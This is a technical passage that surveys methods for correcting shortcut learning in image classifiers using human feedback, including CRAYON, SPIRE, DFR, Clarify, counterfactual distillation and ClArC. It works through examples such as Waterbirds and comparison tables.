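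Here S is a group of pixels that someone has marked in image i, and t is the influence S should have, which is zero for a spurious cue. One advantage of using β is that the software can compute it during an ordinary forward pass, while training on a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of time and memory.

Their medical test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. A program, rather than a person, marked the patches by dividing each photograph into segments and picking out those whose colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This rule would presumably do badly on darker skin. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

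| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, after deleting images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2017 loss | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The gain over ordinary training is small, and deleting the patched images achieved half of it on the patch-free test. But this test could hardly have shown a large benefit, because it had no malignant lesions with patches, the cases where the shortcut would do the most harm. The poor result for the 2017 loss is also weaker evidence against it than it appears, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train with it in small batches and kept them from searching widely for good settings.

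They also gave each class of handwritten digit its own colour and inverted the colours in the test set. This cue covers the digit itself, so an annotator has no separate area to mark. The researchers instead penalised the influence of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the 2017 loss left it at 0.2%. Guessing would give 10%. Neither penalty came close to removing this overlapping cue, but both worked on Decoy MNIST, where the cue is a square in the corner. There the 2017 loss was slightly ahead, with 99.0% accuracy against 97.2%.

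### Flat at the training images, steep in between

An input gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose one input records whether a tag is absent (0) or present (1). The model's output could be flat near 0 and 1 but climb steeply around 0.5. The gradient for that input would then be zero at every training image, and so would the 2017 penalty, even though adding the tag would change the model's answer.

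*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) shows the same effect in a two-dimensional example. The penalised model's decision boundary does not depend on the irrelevant input close to each training point, but varies with it between those points. Strong smoothing with the λ₂ term fixed this, though smoothing can also reduce accuracy because it restrains the model's use of core features too. The paper proposes training the model to keep its predictions stable while the marked inputs vary, but acknowledges that this also has limits when many inputs are irrelevant.

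Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the worst case near each training image:

λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant pixels, ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, and ξ is a change to the marked pixels of size less than ε. If the gradient on those pixels stays below δ for every such change, none of these changes can move the output by more than δε. The model in the tag example would no longer avoid the penalty, provided ε was large enough to reach the steep part.

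Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues try three approximations: sampling random changes, searching for a bad one, and calculating an upper bound. They report that accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher on average than with earlier methods, and that the corrections were effective even when only 20% of the training examples had masks. They also found that the accuracy of the masks mattered more than their number.

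### Training on yes-or-no answers

CRAYON doesn't need people to supply masks because it turns the model's old saliency map into one. Lee and colleagues used the crowdworkers' answers in CRAYON-Attention, the version that redirects the saliency maps. Another version, CRAYON-Pruning, removes neurons. The saliency maps come from Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map in a late convolutional layer by how strongly it affects the class score, then adds the weighted maps into one coarse image.

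Let M be the map of the original model for some image, which stays fixed, and M′ the map of the model during retraining. The software divides each map by its largest value, so the brightest region always has the value 1. The loss has three ingredients:

- Prediction: L_pred = −log p_θ(y | x), for every image
- Maps that people approved: L_rel = Σ M′(1 − M)
- Maps that people rejected: L_irrel = Σ M′M

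The sums in L_rel and L_irrel run over the regions of the map. With R for the set of images whose maps people approved and I for those whose maps they rejected, the total is:

L = Σ L_pred + (α/|R|) Σ_R L_rel + (β/|I|) Σ_I L_irrel

Suppose an image has four regions and the old map is (1, 0.2, 0.1, 0). If the workers rejected this map, the penalty for leaving it unchanged is 1×1 + 0.2×0.2 + 0.1×0.1 + 0×0 = 1.05. The table also shows the penalties for two other maps, and what the penalties would be if the workers had approved the old map.

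| New map | Cost after a "no" | Cost after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2, 0.1, 0) | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.2, 1, 0.3) | 0.24 | 1.36 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |

After a "no", the map with the lowest penalty puts all its highlighting on the fourth region, which was dark before. The model can't avoid the penalty by dimming the whole map, because the brightest region always counts as 1. But the penalty is zero whether the fourth region contains the bird or another spurious cue, so a "no" only pushes the highlighting away from where it was. A "yes" is more specific, since it penalises highlighting in every region except the one that was brightest. The map with the lowest penalty after a "yes" is (1, 0, 0, 0), which is slightly more concentrated than the map that the workers approved.

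Lee and colleagues compared CRAYON-Attention with twelve other methods. One of these, from *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), guides the maps with boxes around the relevant objects, and that paper tested it with boxes on as few as 1% of the images. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the methods, averaged over five runs except for the original model.

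| Method | Labels | Waterbirds | Biased CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 28.35% | 32.60% |
| Longer ordinary training | None | 22.49% | 37.82% |
| 2017 loss | Masks | 53.96% | 42.16% |
| Box method | Boxes | 66.36% | 33.34% |
| CRAYON-Attention | Yes or no | 72.31% | 83.29% |

Longer ordinary training did not fix the Waterbirds model, so the gain there must come from the maps and labels. Yes-or-no answers also beat masks, which is more surprising because masks contain more information. The competing methods even had an advantage on Waterbirds, because their masks came with the dataset rather than from crowdworkers. Lee and colleagues suggest that binary masks are a poor match for continuous saliency maps. But the methods also differ in the kind of map and the form of the loss, so the comparison doesn't show that yes-or-no labels are better in themselves. One method that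 used no human labels reached 61.65% on Waterbirds, well above the 2017 loss with a full set of masks.

The ranking isn't stable either. *CRAYON*, an earlier version of the same work by Lee, Payani and Chau, compared the methods using labels that a program generated from the birds' known positions. CRAYON-Attention reached 47.91% on Waterbirds, behind the box method's 51.28%. The starting models and settings also differed, so the cause is hard to identify. On the Backgrounds Challenge, a nine-class collection, the later version found almost no difference between the two methods. With backgrounds shuffled between images, CRAYON-Attention got 80.85% right and the box method 80.82%, compared with 78.27% for the original model.

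### How much the "no" labels contribute

To see how much each kind of label contributed, the researchers switched off L_rel and L_irrel one at a time in both versions of the study. The table gives the worst-group accuracies.

| Labels used | Waterbirds, crowdworkers | Biased CelebA, crowdworkers | Waterbirds, program | Biased CelebA, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" | 72.31% | 83.29% | 47.91% | 74.41% |
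| Only "yes" | 67.38% | 77.48% | 36.48% | 62.09% |
| Only "no" | 46.57% | 67.32% | 32.87% | 42.79% |
| Neither | 22.49% | 37.82% | 31.71% | 30.40% |

In every column, the maps that people approved were more useful than the ones they rejected. With the crowdworkers' labels on Waterbirds, the "no" answers alone gave about half of the full improvement over longer training, and the "yes" answers alone gave about 90%. With the program's labels on the same images, the "no" answers added barely one point.

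A project that asks experts to label only the shortcut errors would collect the "no" answers and discard the approvals, which are more valuable. Keeping the approvals adds little work, since an annotator looking for errors has to inspect the good maps anyway. But annotators can approve a map only when the model uses the right evidence, so a model that relied on the background in every image would provide no approvals.

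"No" answers helped much more on the face images than on the bird images, probably because the background surrounds the bird, so highlighting that moves off one patch of water can move to another. A mask of the whole background would prevent this. The 2017 loss with masks reached 53.96% on Waterbirds, more than the "no" answers alone, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

The comparison may also somewhat understate the value of the "no" labels. In the crowdworker experiment on Waterbirds, the weight α on approved maps was 10,000,000 and the weight β on rejected maps was 200,000. Setting α to zero left only the penalty on rejected maps, which was tuned to work alongside a much stronger term. A larger β might have achieved more on its own.

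In some tasks, people can recognise wrong evidence but not right evidence. Schramowski and colleagues prefer to penalise wrong reasons partly because even a specialist can't be sure what a valid map looks like for a leaf at an early stage of infection. Anyone can approve a highlight on a bird, but a plant scientist who approved one on a leaf without visible spots might be guessing, and L_rel would then train the model to keep using whatever it had found there.

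### Fewer labels, and labels for another model

CRAYON-Attention needs few labels. Lee and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds correction with labels for 500 randomly chosen images out of 4,795. They report a worst-group accuracy of 83.64% and an average group accuracy of 69.69%, which is impossible because the worst of four groups can't be better than their mean. The two figures are almost certainly swapped. If so, worst-group accuracy was 69.69%, less than three points below the result with all the labels. On Biased CelebA, the earlier version reached 80.64% with labels for 1,000 images and 82.27% with labels for all 20,200.

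A random sample of 500 Waterbirds images would contain only about 25 of the 240 exceptions, including about six waterbirds on land, so the correction can't depend on people labelling many minority-group images. Approving or rejecting maps on typical images seems to be enough. Retraining on Waterbirds took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

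Labels made for one model can also be used to correct another. Lee and colleagues trained five networks of a newer design, ConvNeXt, and corrected them using the old ResNet-50 maps and the workers' judgements of those maps. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 66.23% to 76.73% on Waterbirds and from 26.76% to 49.50% on Biased CelebA. This is possible because an approved map shows where the evidence, such as a bird, is in the photograph, and that location is the same for every network.

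A rejected map is less likely to transfer to a new network, because it records where the old network went wrong and the new one may go wrong somewhere else. This might be one reason the ConvNeXt networks scored so far below the ResNet-50's 83.29% on the same faces. A hospital that replaced its X-ray model could probably reuse its old labels, but would be wise to have its radiologists judge some of the new model's maps as well.

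## Adding, reweighting or generating training examples

Instead of adding an explanation penalty to the loss, developers can keep the ordinary loss and use the expert labels to change the training data until the spurious cue no longer predicts the class. Relying on the cue then no longer lowers the loss, so training stops favouring it.

### Balancing 800 images

Suppose a training set contains 400 waterbirds and 400 landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 98% of each class. The set then has four groups: 392 waterbirds on water, 8 waterbirds on land, 8 landbirds on water and 392 landbirds on land. A rule based only on the background would classify 98% of the images correctly. Many of Delzer and Bender's datasets were about this imbalanced. The table shows three ways to balance the groups.

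| | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 392 | 8 | 8 | 392 | 800 |
| Discard majority images | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Count minority images 49 times | 392 | 8 × 49 | 8 × 49 | 392 | 800 |
| Add 384 images to each minority group | 392 | 392 | 392 | 392 | 1,568 |

All three bring the background-only rule down to 50%, no better than guessing. Discarding removes 96% of the images. Reweighting keeps every image, but the model still trains on only eight different waterbirds on land, and a large network can memorise eight images. Once it has, the loss on them is so close to zero that multiplying it by 49 makes little difference. Adding images avoids both problems but requires finding or making 768 pictures of a rare kind. A partial correction also helps. With 100 more images in each minority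 group, the background-only rule would score 78.4%.

### Editing real images

One way to get the missing images is to edit the ones that already exist. Teso and Kersting's CAIPI, from *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), does this inside a labelling loop:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example and shows the user the model's prediction, with an explanation that gives a weight to each component of the input, such as a word or an image region.
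2. The user supplies the correct class. If the prediction was right for the wrong reason, the user also marks the components that influenced it and should not have.
3. For each marked component, the program makes c copies of the example. Each copy keeps the correct class but has a random value in place of that component.
4. The program adds the copies to the training set, refits the model and picks another example.

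Marking a set C of components gives c|C| new examples. Suppose a user corrects 100 typical bird photographs by marking the background, and the program makes five copies of each with a random choice of land or water. About 250 of the 500 copies will be counterexamples, in which the background points to the wrong class. The background-only rule then scores (784 + 250)/1,300, or 79.5%. If the program always chose the opposite background, the rule would score 60.3%.

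The method depends on the explanations, which can be arbitrarily bad early in training, when the model still fits the data poorly. The replacement can also become a new cue. If a program covers the source tag with noise only in photographs of horses, the noise predicts "horse" as well as the tag did.

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents SPIRE, a method that plans its edits to avoid such artefacts. The researchers used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines around the objects. Their uncorrected model detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in those without. When a program removed the people from photographs that had both, the model changed its answer 63% of the time. A saliency map for one of these photographs could easily have made the person look irrelevant. The user judges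 whether each such pattern is spurious, once per pair of objects rather than once per image, but the program needs the outlines to make its edits.

The program then adds and removes rackets as well as people. Let p be the share of photographs with people that also contain a racket. When the two usually appear together and half the photographs contain a racket, the program applies each kind of edit to (2p − 1)/(2p) of the eligible images. With 800 photographs and p = 0.98, each kind of edit has 392 eligible images, and the program makes edited copies of 49% of them, or 192.

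| Edit | Copies | Racket in the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the people from a photograph with both | 192 | Yes |
| Remove the racket from a photograph with both | 192 | No |
| Add a racket to a photograph with neither | 192 | Yes |
| Add a person to a photograph with neither | 192 | No |

Each minority group gains the 384 images it needs. Removing an object may leave a grey box, but half of the copies with a box contain a racket and half don't, so the box doesn't help predict whether a racket is present. If the program had removed only people, every photograph with a grey box would have contained a racket. The pasted objects don't help predict this either.

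The plan fails when the cue indicates that the object is absent. In COCO, for example, photographs with cats rarely contain ties. Balancing that pair means that every copy with an added object contains a tie and every copy with a removed object does not, so the traces of editing perfectly predict whether a tie is present.

Retraining can work despite such traces. Plumb and colleagues also trained a model to tell runways from streets, where aeroplanes were the spurious cue. Their program could remove an aeroplane but could not turn a runway into a street, so the grey boxes were as closely tied to the class as the aeroplanes had been. Even so, average precision on balanced data rose from 48.9 to 83.2. The test photographs were unedited, so the model couldn't have gained from the boxes.

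The benefit was much smaller on the whole of COCO. The program examined about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Correcting all 29 raised average precision on balanced data from 46.2 to 47.3 and reduced the average gap between detecting an object with and without its usual companion by 14.2%. In a controlled test, the researchers made the correlation between paired objects almost perfect, but for five of 13 pairs the model still lost little or no balanced accuracy. Those correlations had not produced much of a shortcut, which is a reason to check the model before editing anything.

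### Refitting only the last layer

A small balanced dataset may be enough if most of the network stays unchanged. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Developers first train the whole network on all the data. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of features, and the last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of these features. The developers then freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on a smaller dataset in which every group is the same size.

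Suppose z₁ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, while z₂ is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If ordinary training produces the waterbird score z₁ + 3z₂, a waterbird on land gets 1 − 3 = −2, so the model classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced dataset, z₂ does not predict the class, so refitting moves its weight towards zero and the same bird gets a score of about 1.

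DFR assumes that the network already represents the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary training produces features of both the object and the background. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes, in setting out the argument for the method, that these features must also be separate enough. If the network passed on only the sum z₁ + z₂, both minority groups would have the value 0, and no weight could separate them. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They instead fitted the new classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

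A shortage of minority examples is a more common problem. In a balanced set, no group can be larger than the smallest one, so the 800 bird photographs would give a set of only 32. ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, and a linear layer with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of 32 images, including one based on irrelevant details. Delzer and Bender note that DFR also works better when the balanced images were not part of the original training data, which means holding back some of the few minority examples.

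Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, measured the effect of a smaller balanced set. They compared DFR with their own method, DISPEL, which also refits the last layer but uses mixed features. DISPEL mixes the features z of an image from a larger, unbalanced set with the features z′ of an example of the same class from the balanced set, giving (1 − s)z + sz′, where the setting s controls the balanced example's share. The table gives worst-group accuracies. The CelebA task here is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious cue.

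| Balanced examples | Waterbirds, DFR | Waterbirds, DISPEL | CelebA, DFR | CelebA, DISPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the smallest group allowed | 91.8% | 92.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| Ten per group | 81.8% | 89.4% | 72.0% | 86.6% |

DFR lost 10 points on one dataset and 15 on the other, and mixing recovered most of the loss. Mixing also helped when a group was missing altogether. Xue and colleagues took a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless and removed every harmless training comment that mentioned Black people. DFR then reached a worst-group accuracy of 18.2%, almost the same as the uncorrected model's 17.9%. DISPEL reached 62.8% by mixing the features of toxic comments that mentioned Black people into those of harmless comments.

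### Turning a sentence into weights

DFR and DISPEL need group labels, so someone has to know the cue and record it for at least some images. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) replaces these labels with a sentence from the user. Its interface shows validation images from one class, with those the model classified correctly on the left and those it got wrong on the right. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

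A model called CLIP, which represents images and text as lists of numbers in a common space, then scores how well each image matches the phrase. The interface shows which validation images score above a threshold and how well the phrase separates mistakes from correct answers, so the user can try other wordings. Once the user settles on a phrase, the program splits that class's training images at the threshold into D₁ and D₂ and refits the last layer with the loss

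max(L(D₁), L(D₂))

where L(D) is the average loss on a subset. If the average loss is 0.9 on waterbirds that match "forest" and 0.1 on the rest, only the forest images affect the next training step. In effect they have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, until the losses are equal or the order reverses. The program recalculates this for each small batch of images.

Lee, Lam and colleagues tested the system with 26 non-experts, who took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. The table compares worst-group accuracies for the same kind of network. The CelebA task is again to identify blond hair.

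| Training | Human input | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary, with classes balanced | None | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| Clarify, average participant | Phrases | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Clarify, best participant | Phrases | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| DFR | Group labels | 78.7% | 90.6% |

These are good results for a few minutes' work by untrained people, although overall accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.0% to 84.1% for the average participant. They are also somewhat optimistic, because each participant wrote several phrases and the researchers counted the one that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. Choosing that phrase requires the group labels it was meant to replace, so in practice a user would have to rely on the interface's score.

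Some participants found the intended cues, with phrases such as "forest" and "men", while others wrote "flightless birds" or "length of leg". Several noticed that the model also failed on bleached and darker blond hair, which the dataset's usual groups don't record. The researchers used the interface on ImageNet and found 31 further weaknesses, such as sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% but lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Not all of these weaknesses are clearly shortcuts, since a model can fail on an unusual subset because those images are harder.

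The method needs enough mistakes for a person to see a pattern. A validation set of 200 bird photographs with the same 98% link between bird and background would contain two waterbirds on land and two landbirds on water. Describing the pattern in a sentence also adds no new images, so the last layer still has to learn from the few exceptions in the training set.

### Generating the missing images

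Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) gets new minority-group images from the model's own mistakes. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* introduced it in 2023, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* revised it in 2025. The later version works like this:

1. The program takes a training image of class y and picks a different class as the target.
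2. Software alters the image until the model assigns it to the target class.
3. A teacher compares the two images and judges whether the class truly changed.
4. If it didn't, the counterfactual is false, and the program adds the altered image to the training set with its original label y.
5. After going through the dataset, the developers retrain the model and start again.

The follicle images show why this balances the data. They include 776 small primordial follicles, 459 large growing ones, 155 large primordial ones and 117 small growing ones, so size alone classifies 82% correctly. If the software shrinks a large growing follicle until the model classifies it as primordial, the teacher still labels it growing. The program then adds the image to the training data as a small growing follicle, which is the rarest group. In the example with 800 bird photographs, one false counterfactual from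 each of the 784 majority images would raise each minority group from 8 images to 400.

The new images also have a strong effect on training because the model gets them wrong. In the 2023 experiments, the software kept altering an image until the model was 80% confident in the target class. With two classes, the original label then has a probability of 0.2, which gives a loss of −log 0.2, or about 1.6. The loss for a photograph classified correctly with 99% confidence is only about 0.01. The researchers chose 80% as a compromise, because an image at the decision boundary would hardly move the boundary, while a much larger change could destroy the connection with the original.

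The 2023 version adds true counterfactuals with the target class as their label, while the 2025 version discards them. A model that relies on a cue usually changes its prediction only when the cue changes. If the class has truly changed too, the image has probably moved from one majority group to the other, and adding it would increase the imbalance.

CFKD uses feedback accuracy to decide when to stop, because a model can score well on ordinary validation accuracy by using the shortcut. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals from validation images that the teacher accepts as true, so it is only as reliable as the teacher. If the model relies on the core feature, changing its answer should require changing that feature, and the share should approach 1. In one of the 2023 tests, feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on unbiased test images, while ordinary validation accuracy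 moved in the opposite direction.

### How much of the evidence involves people

The follicle study in the 2023 paper used human feedback on three rounds of 100 counterfactuals each. Saliency maps had shown only that the model was not using the expected features. The counterfactuals showed that it was using size. Before the correction, the software turned a growing follicle into a primordial one by changing only its size. Afterwards, it had to remove granulosa cells. This is encouraging, but it rests on visual judgement of the images, because the researchers had no unbiased test set and so reported no accuracy.

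Larger tests of CFKD used a model as the teacher, trained on data in which the cue did not predict the class. The student had to recognise blond hair in images with one of three artificial cues: the opacity of a watermark, the brightness of the image or a colour shift. Uncorrected models scored as low as 50% on unbiased test images. CFKD brought their scores closer to the teacher's 91%, even when the cue matched the class in every training image. DFR can't work in that case because two of the combinations of class and cue have no examples. On the brightness cue, a human teacher performed about as well as the model teacher, as did a person who used SpRAy to group similar edits and reject whole clusters at once.

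The 2025 paper compared four teachers after one round of CFKD. The task was to classify the brightness of a small square, and the spurious cue was the brightness of the background.

| Teacher | How it judged the counterfactuals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Used a network trained on data without the spurious link | Largest improvement |
| Person | Compared the two images | Improvement |
| Mask | Checked whether most of the change lay outside the square | Improvement |
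| Random | Kept or discarded each image with equal probability | Fell to chance, or 50% |

The random teacher tested whether extra generated images help regardless of the feedback. It made the model worse because it kept some images in which the square really had changed class and gave them their old, now incorrect labels. This is good evidence that wrong verdicts do harm, but weaker evidence that the verdicts caused the improvement, because correctly labelled extra images might have helped without them. Another experiment tested that more directly by altering images with the same generative model but no teacher. Average group accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 54.9%, compared with 94.5% for CFKD with a model teacher.

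The conditions for the human teacher were rather easy. Anyone can see which square changed, and the correlation between cue and class was 0.6, compared with 0.96 in the main experiments. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, the cue matched the class in 80% of the images in the teacher comparison and 98% in the main experiments. The main results all come from model teachers, including a rise in average group accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9% on the follicles. A model teacher may also pass on more than a correction, since it learned from additional data. CFKD improved the student even when the training set had no spurious correlation. The researchers attribute this to other, unknown cues, but the teacher's extra data could also explain it. The 2023 paper points out that a developer who had such data should simply train on it.

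### When the generated images are poor

CFKD needs good image edits as well as a good teacher. Following the gradient directly on the pixels can change a model's answer by adding noise that a person can hardly see, and a teacher would learn nothing about the model's strategy from such an image. CFKD therefore edits images with a generative model, which has learned what realistic images look like. The 2025 paper compared several programs that do this, all with 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96. The table gives average group accuracies.

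| Software | Cancer tissue, hospital cue | Smiling, watermark cue | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected model) | 55.3% | 51.4% | 51.1% |
| SCE | 78.7% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| FastDiME | 50.8% | 60.6% | 88.1% |
| ACE | 55.3% | 79.4% | 51.1% |
| DiME | 48.4% | 62.1% | 51.1% |

Only SCE, which the researchers chose for CFKD, helped on all three tasks, and two of the other programs made the tissue model worse. The researchers explain that some programs tend to change features that cover few pixels, fail to reach the target class or keep making the same kind of edit. SCE smooths the model's gradients to avoid getting stuck, blocks changes it has already tried on an image and limits each edit to one feature. These results suggest that CFKD depends heavily on which program makes the edits.

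### Several cues and many classes

A second spurious cue makes balancing much harder. Suppose the 800 bird photographs also have watermarks that match the class 98% of the time, independently of the background. Each class of 400 then has about 384 images in which both cues match, eight with only the background wrong and eight with only the watermark wrong. The expected number with both wrong is 400 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.16, so there is probably no such image. Balancing across all eight groups would then leave DFR with no training images.

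CFKD should cope better, because SCE can make several counterfactuals from one image, each changing a different feature. Delzer and Bender describe this as a theoretical advantage, and their tests covered one cue at a time. They also warn that the work grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, every image has nine possible targets, so 1,000 images would require 9,000 verdicts in each round, even with one counterfactual per target.

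## Removing the marked feature inside the network

Besides rebalancing the training data, developers can look for the spurious cue in the network's internal activity and act on it there. People then only have to say which images contain the cue, without masking it. The cue also doesn't need a specific location in the image. For example, a change in brightness affects every pixel but may show up inside the network as one recognisable pattern.

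### A direction for the cue

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept activation vector is a direction in this space that separates the activations of examples labelled as containing the cue from those of examples labelled as lacking it. TCAV, one of the explanation methods in Adebayo and colleagues' user study, also uses these vectors.

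The traditional way to find the vector is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and use its weights, which point at right angles to the boundary between the sets. Delzer and Bender explain that all the examples should usually come from one class. If the images with water were mostly waterbirds and the images without it mostly landbirds, the vector would point partly towards waterbird features. In the Waterbirds training set, following this advice would mean comparing 1,057 waterbirds on water with only 56 on land.

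### Projecting the cue away

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use the vector in a method called P-ClArC, short for Projective Class Artifact Compensation. It replaces the activations h of every image with

h′ = h − v(v·(h − z))

- h is the image's list of activations at the chosen layer.
- v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1.
- z is the average activation of the examples without the cue.
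- v·(h − z) is the distance between the image and that average, measured along v. To compute it, the software multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.

Subtracting this distance gives every image the same amount of the cue as an average cue-free example and leaves all directions at right angles to v unchanged. Developers insert the formula as an extra layer, without retraining. Anders and colleagues point out that this suppresses the cue but doesn't let the network unlearn its shortcut.

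Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first for the cue and the second for the core feature, and z = (0, 0). An image with the cue has h = (3, 2). If v = (1, 0), then v·h = 3 and h′ = (3, 2) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 2), as intended. If the estimate of v is (0.8, 0.6), then v·h = 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6 and h′ = (3, 2) − (2.88, 2.16) = (0.12, −0.16). The table also includes an image with the same core feature but no cue.

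| | Image with the cue | Image without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | (3, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Corrected with v = (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Corrected with v = (0.8, 0.6) | (0.12, −0.16) | (−0.96, 1.28) |

The inaccurate vector is about 37 degrees off. It removes both the core feature and the cue from the first image, and it distorts the second image, which had no cue. The two images still differ, so later layers can still respond to the cue. A real layer has hundreds of coordinates, so one projection removes a much smaller share of the information, but the same errors can occur.

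### Why the direction is often wrong

A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates the two sets, which may not be the direction in which the cue moves the activations. Suppose the cue adds 1 to the first of two neurons, while an unrelated feature adds the same random amount to both. A classifier can cancel the unrelated feature by subtracting the second neuron from the first, which gives the weights (1, −1). These weights separate the sets perfectly, but the cue moves the activations along (1, 0).

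Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose a simpler calculation in *Navigating Neural Space*. With yes-or-no labels, it amounts to subtracting the average activation of the examples without the cue from the average activation of the examples with it. Given enough examples, the unrelated feature averages out and the result is (1, 0).

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of vector with the change in activations when they added a cue to an image. The cue was a green box in computer-generated pictures of birds and a light reflection in photographs of skin lesions. In the table, 1 means the vector points in the same direction as the change, and 0 means it is at a right angle to it.

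| Examples used to find the vector | Green box, averages | Green box, classifier | Reflection, averages | Reflection, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same images with and without the cue | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary images from the dataset | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The inaccurate vector in the worked example would score 0.80, better than all but one of these. The scores somewhat understate the vectors' accuracy, because they compare the vector with the change in each individual image, and that change varies. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) also compared vectors with the average change over all images, using a different network. By that measure, vectors based on averages scored above 0.9, and those from classifiers scored below 0.6.

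Accurate labels can also produce the wrong vector. In ImageNet's "stole" class (a stole is a kind of shawl), Anders and colleagues found photographs with rounded corners that all showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the label "rounded corners" also marked that stole. Applying the correction at an early layer reduced the influence of the corners. At a later layer, it mainly reduced the influence of the stole, and the corners' share of the saliency map rose. In their other examples, too, simple cues such as borders were easier to isolate in early layers, and complex ones such as a mannequin's head were easier to isolate in later layers.

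Even if v is estimated perfectly, removing it can also remove part of a core feature that the network represents in a similar direction. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that P-ClArC makes the "strong assumption" that all other concepts lie at right angles to v. Bareeva and colleagues found that this assumption failed for the skin photographs. Some images without reflections scored highly along the reflection vector because they showed pale skin or white patches, which might matter for the diagnosis. When they used P-ClArC to remove reflections, band-aids and skin markers from a ResNet-18 network, its accuracy on images with none of these cues fell from 83.3% to 61.0%.

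Applying the projection only when it seemed necessary avoided most of this damage. Accuracy on clean images returned to 83.3% when the program corrected an image only if the network predicted a class associated with one of the cues. It was 83.0% when the program corrected an image only if a detector found a cue. But images that contain a cue still go through the projection, so they can still lose core features. The detector can also miss a cue, in which case the shortcut remains.

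### Penalising sensitivity to the cue

RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), the method that Dreyer and colleagues introduced, keeps the vector but replaces the projection with fine-tuning. It adds this explanation penalty to the ordinary loss:

λ (v · ∇ₕ[m · f(h)])²

Here f(h) gives the class scores that the later layers compute from the activations h, and m selects the classes to correct. The gradient ∇ₕ is with respect to the activations instead of the pixels. Multiplying it by v gives the change in the chosen scores along the cue's direction, and λ is the penalty's weight. This is close to the 2017 loss, but it uses one direction inside the network in place of the marked pixels.

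Suppose the score for "waterbird" is three times the cue coordinate plus the core coordinate. The gradient is (3, 1), so with v = (1, 0) the penalty is 3² = 9, before multiplying by λ. This penalty is zero only when the cue's weight is zero. With v = (0.8, 0.6), the penalty also starts at 9, but the weights (−0.75, 1) would bring it to zero. The network would then still use the core feature correctly, but it would treat the cue as evidence for the opposite class.

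This is still better for clean images than projecting along the same inaccurate vector. P-ClArC leaves the original weights in place, so the score of the cue-free image in the earlier table would go from 2 to 3 × (−0.96) + 1.28 = −1.6, changing the network's answer. With the fine-tuned weights, the score would stay at 2.

During fine-tuning, developers have to freeze all layers up to the one where they measured v. Otherwise the network could start to represent the cue in a different direction, which the penalty would not cover. Fine-tuning VGG-16, an older image network, took about 20% longer with the penalty than ordinary training, and 73% longer with the 2017 loss.

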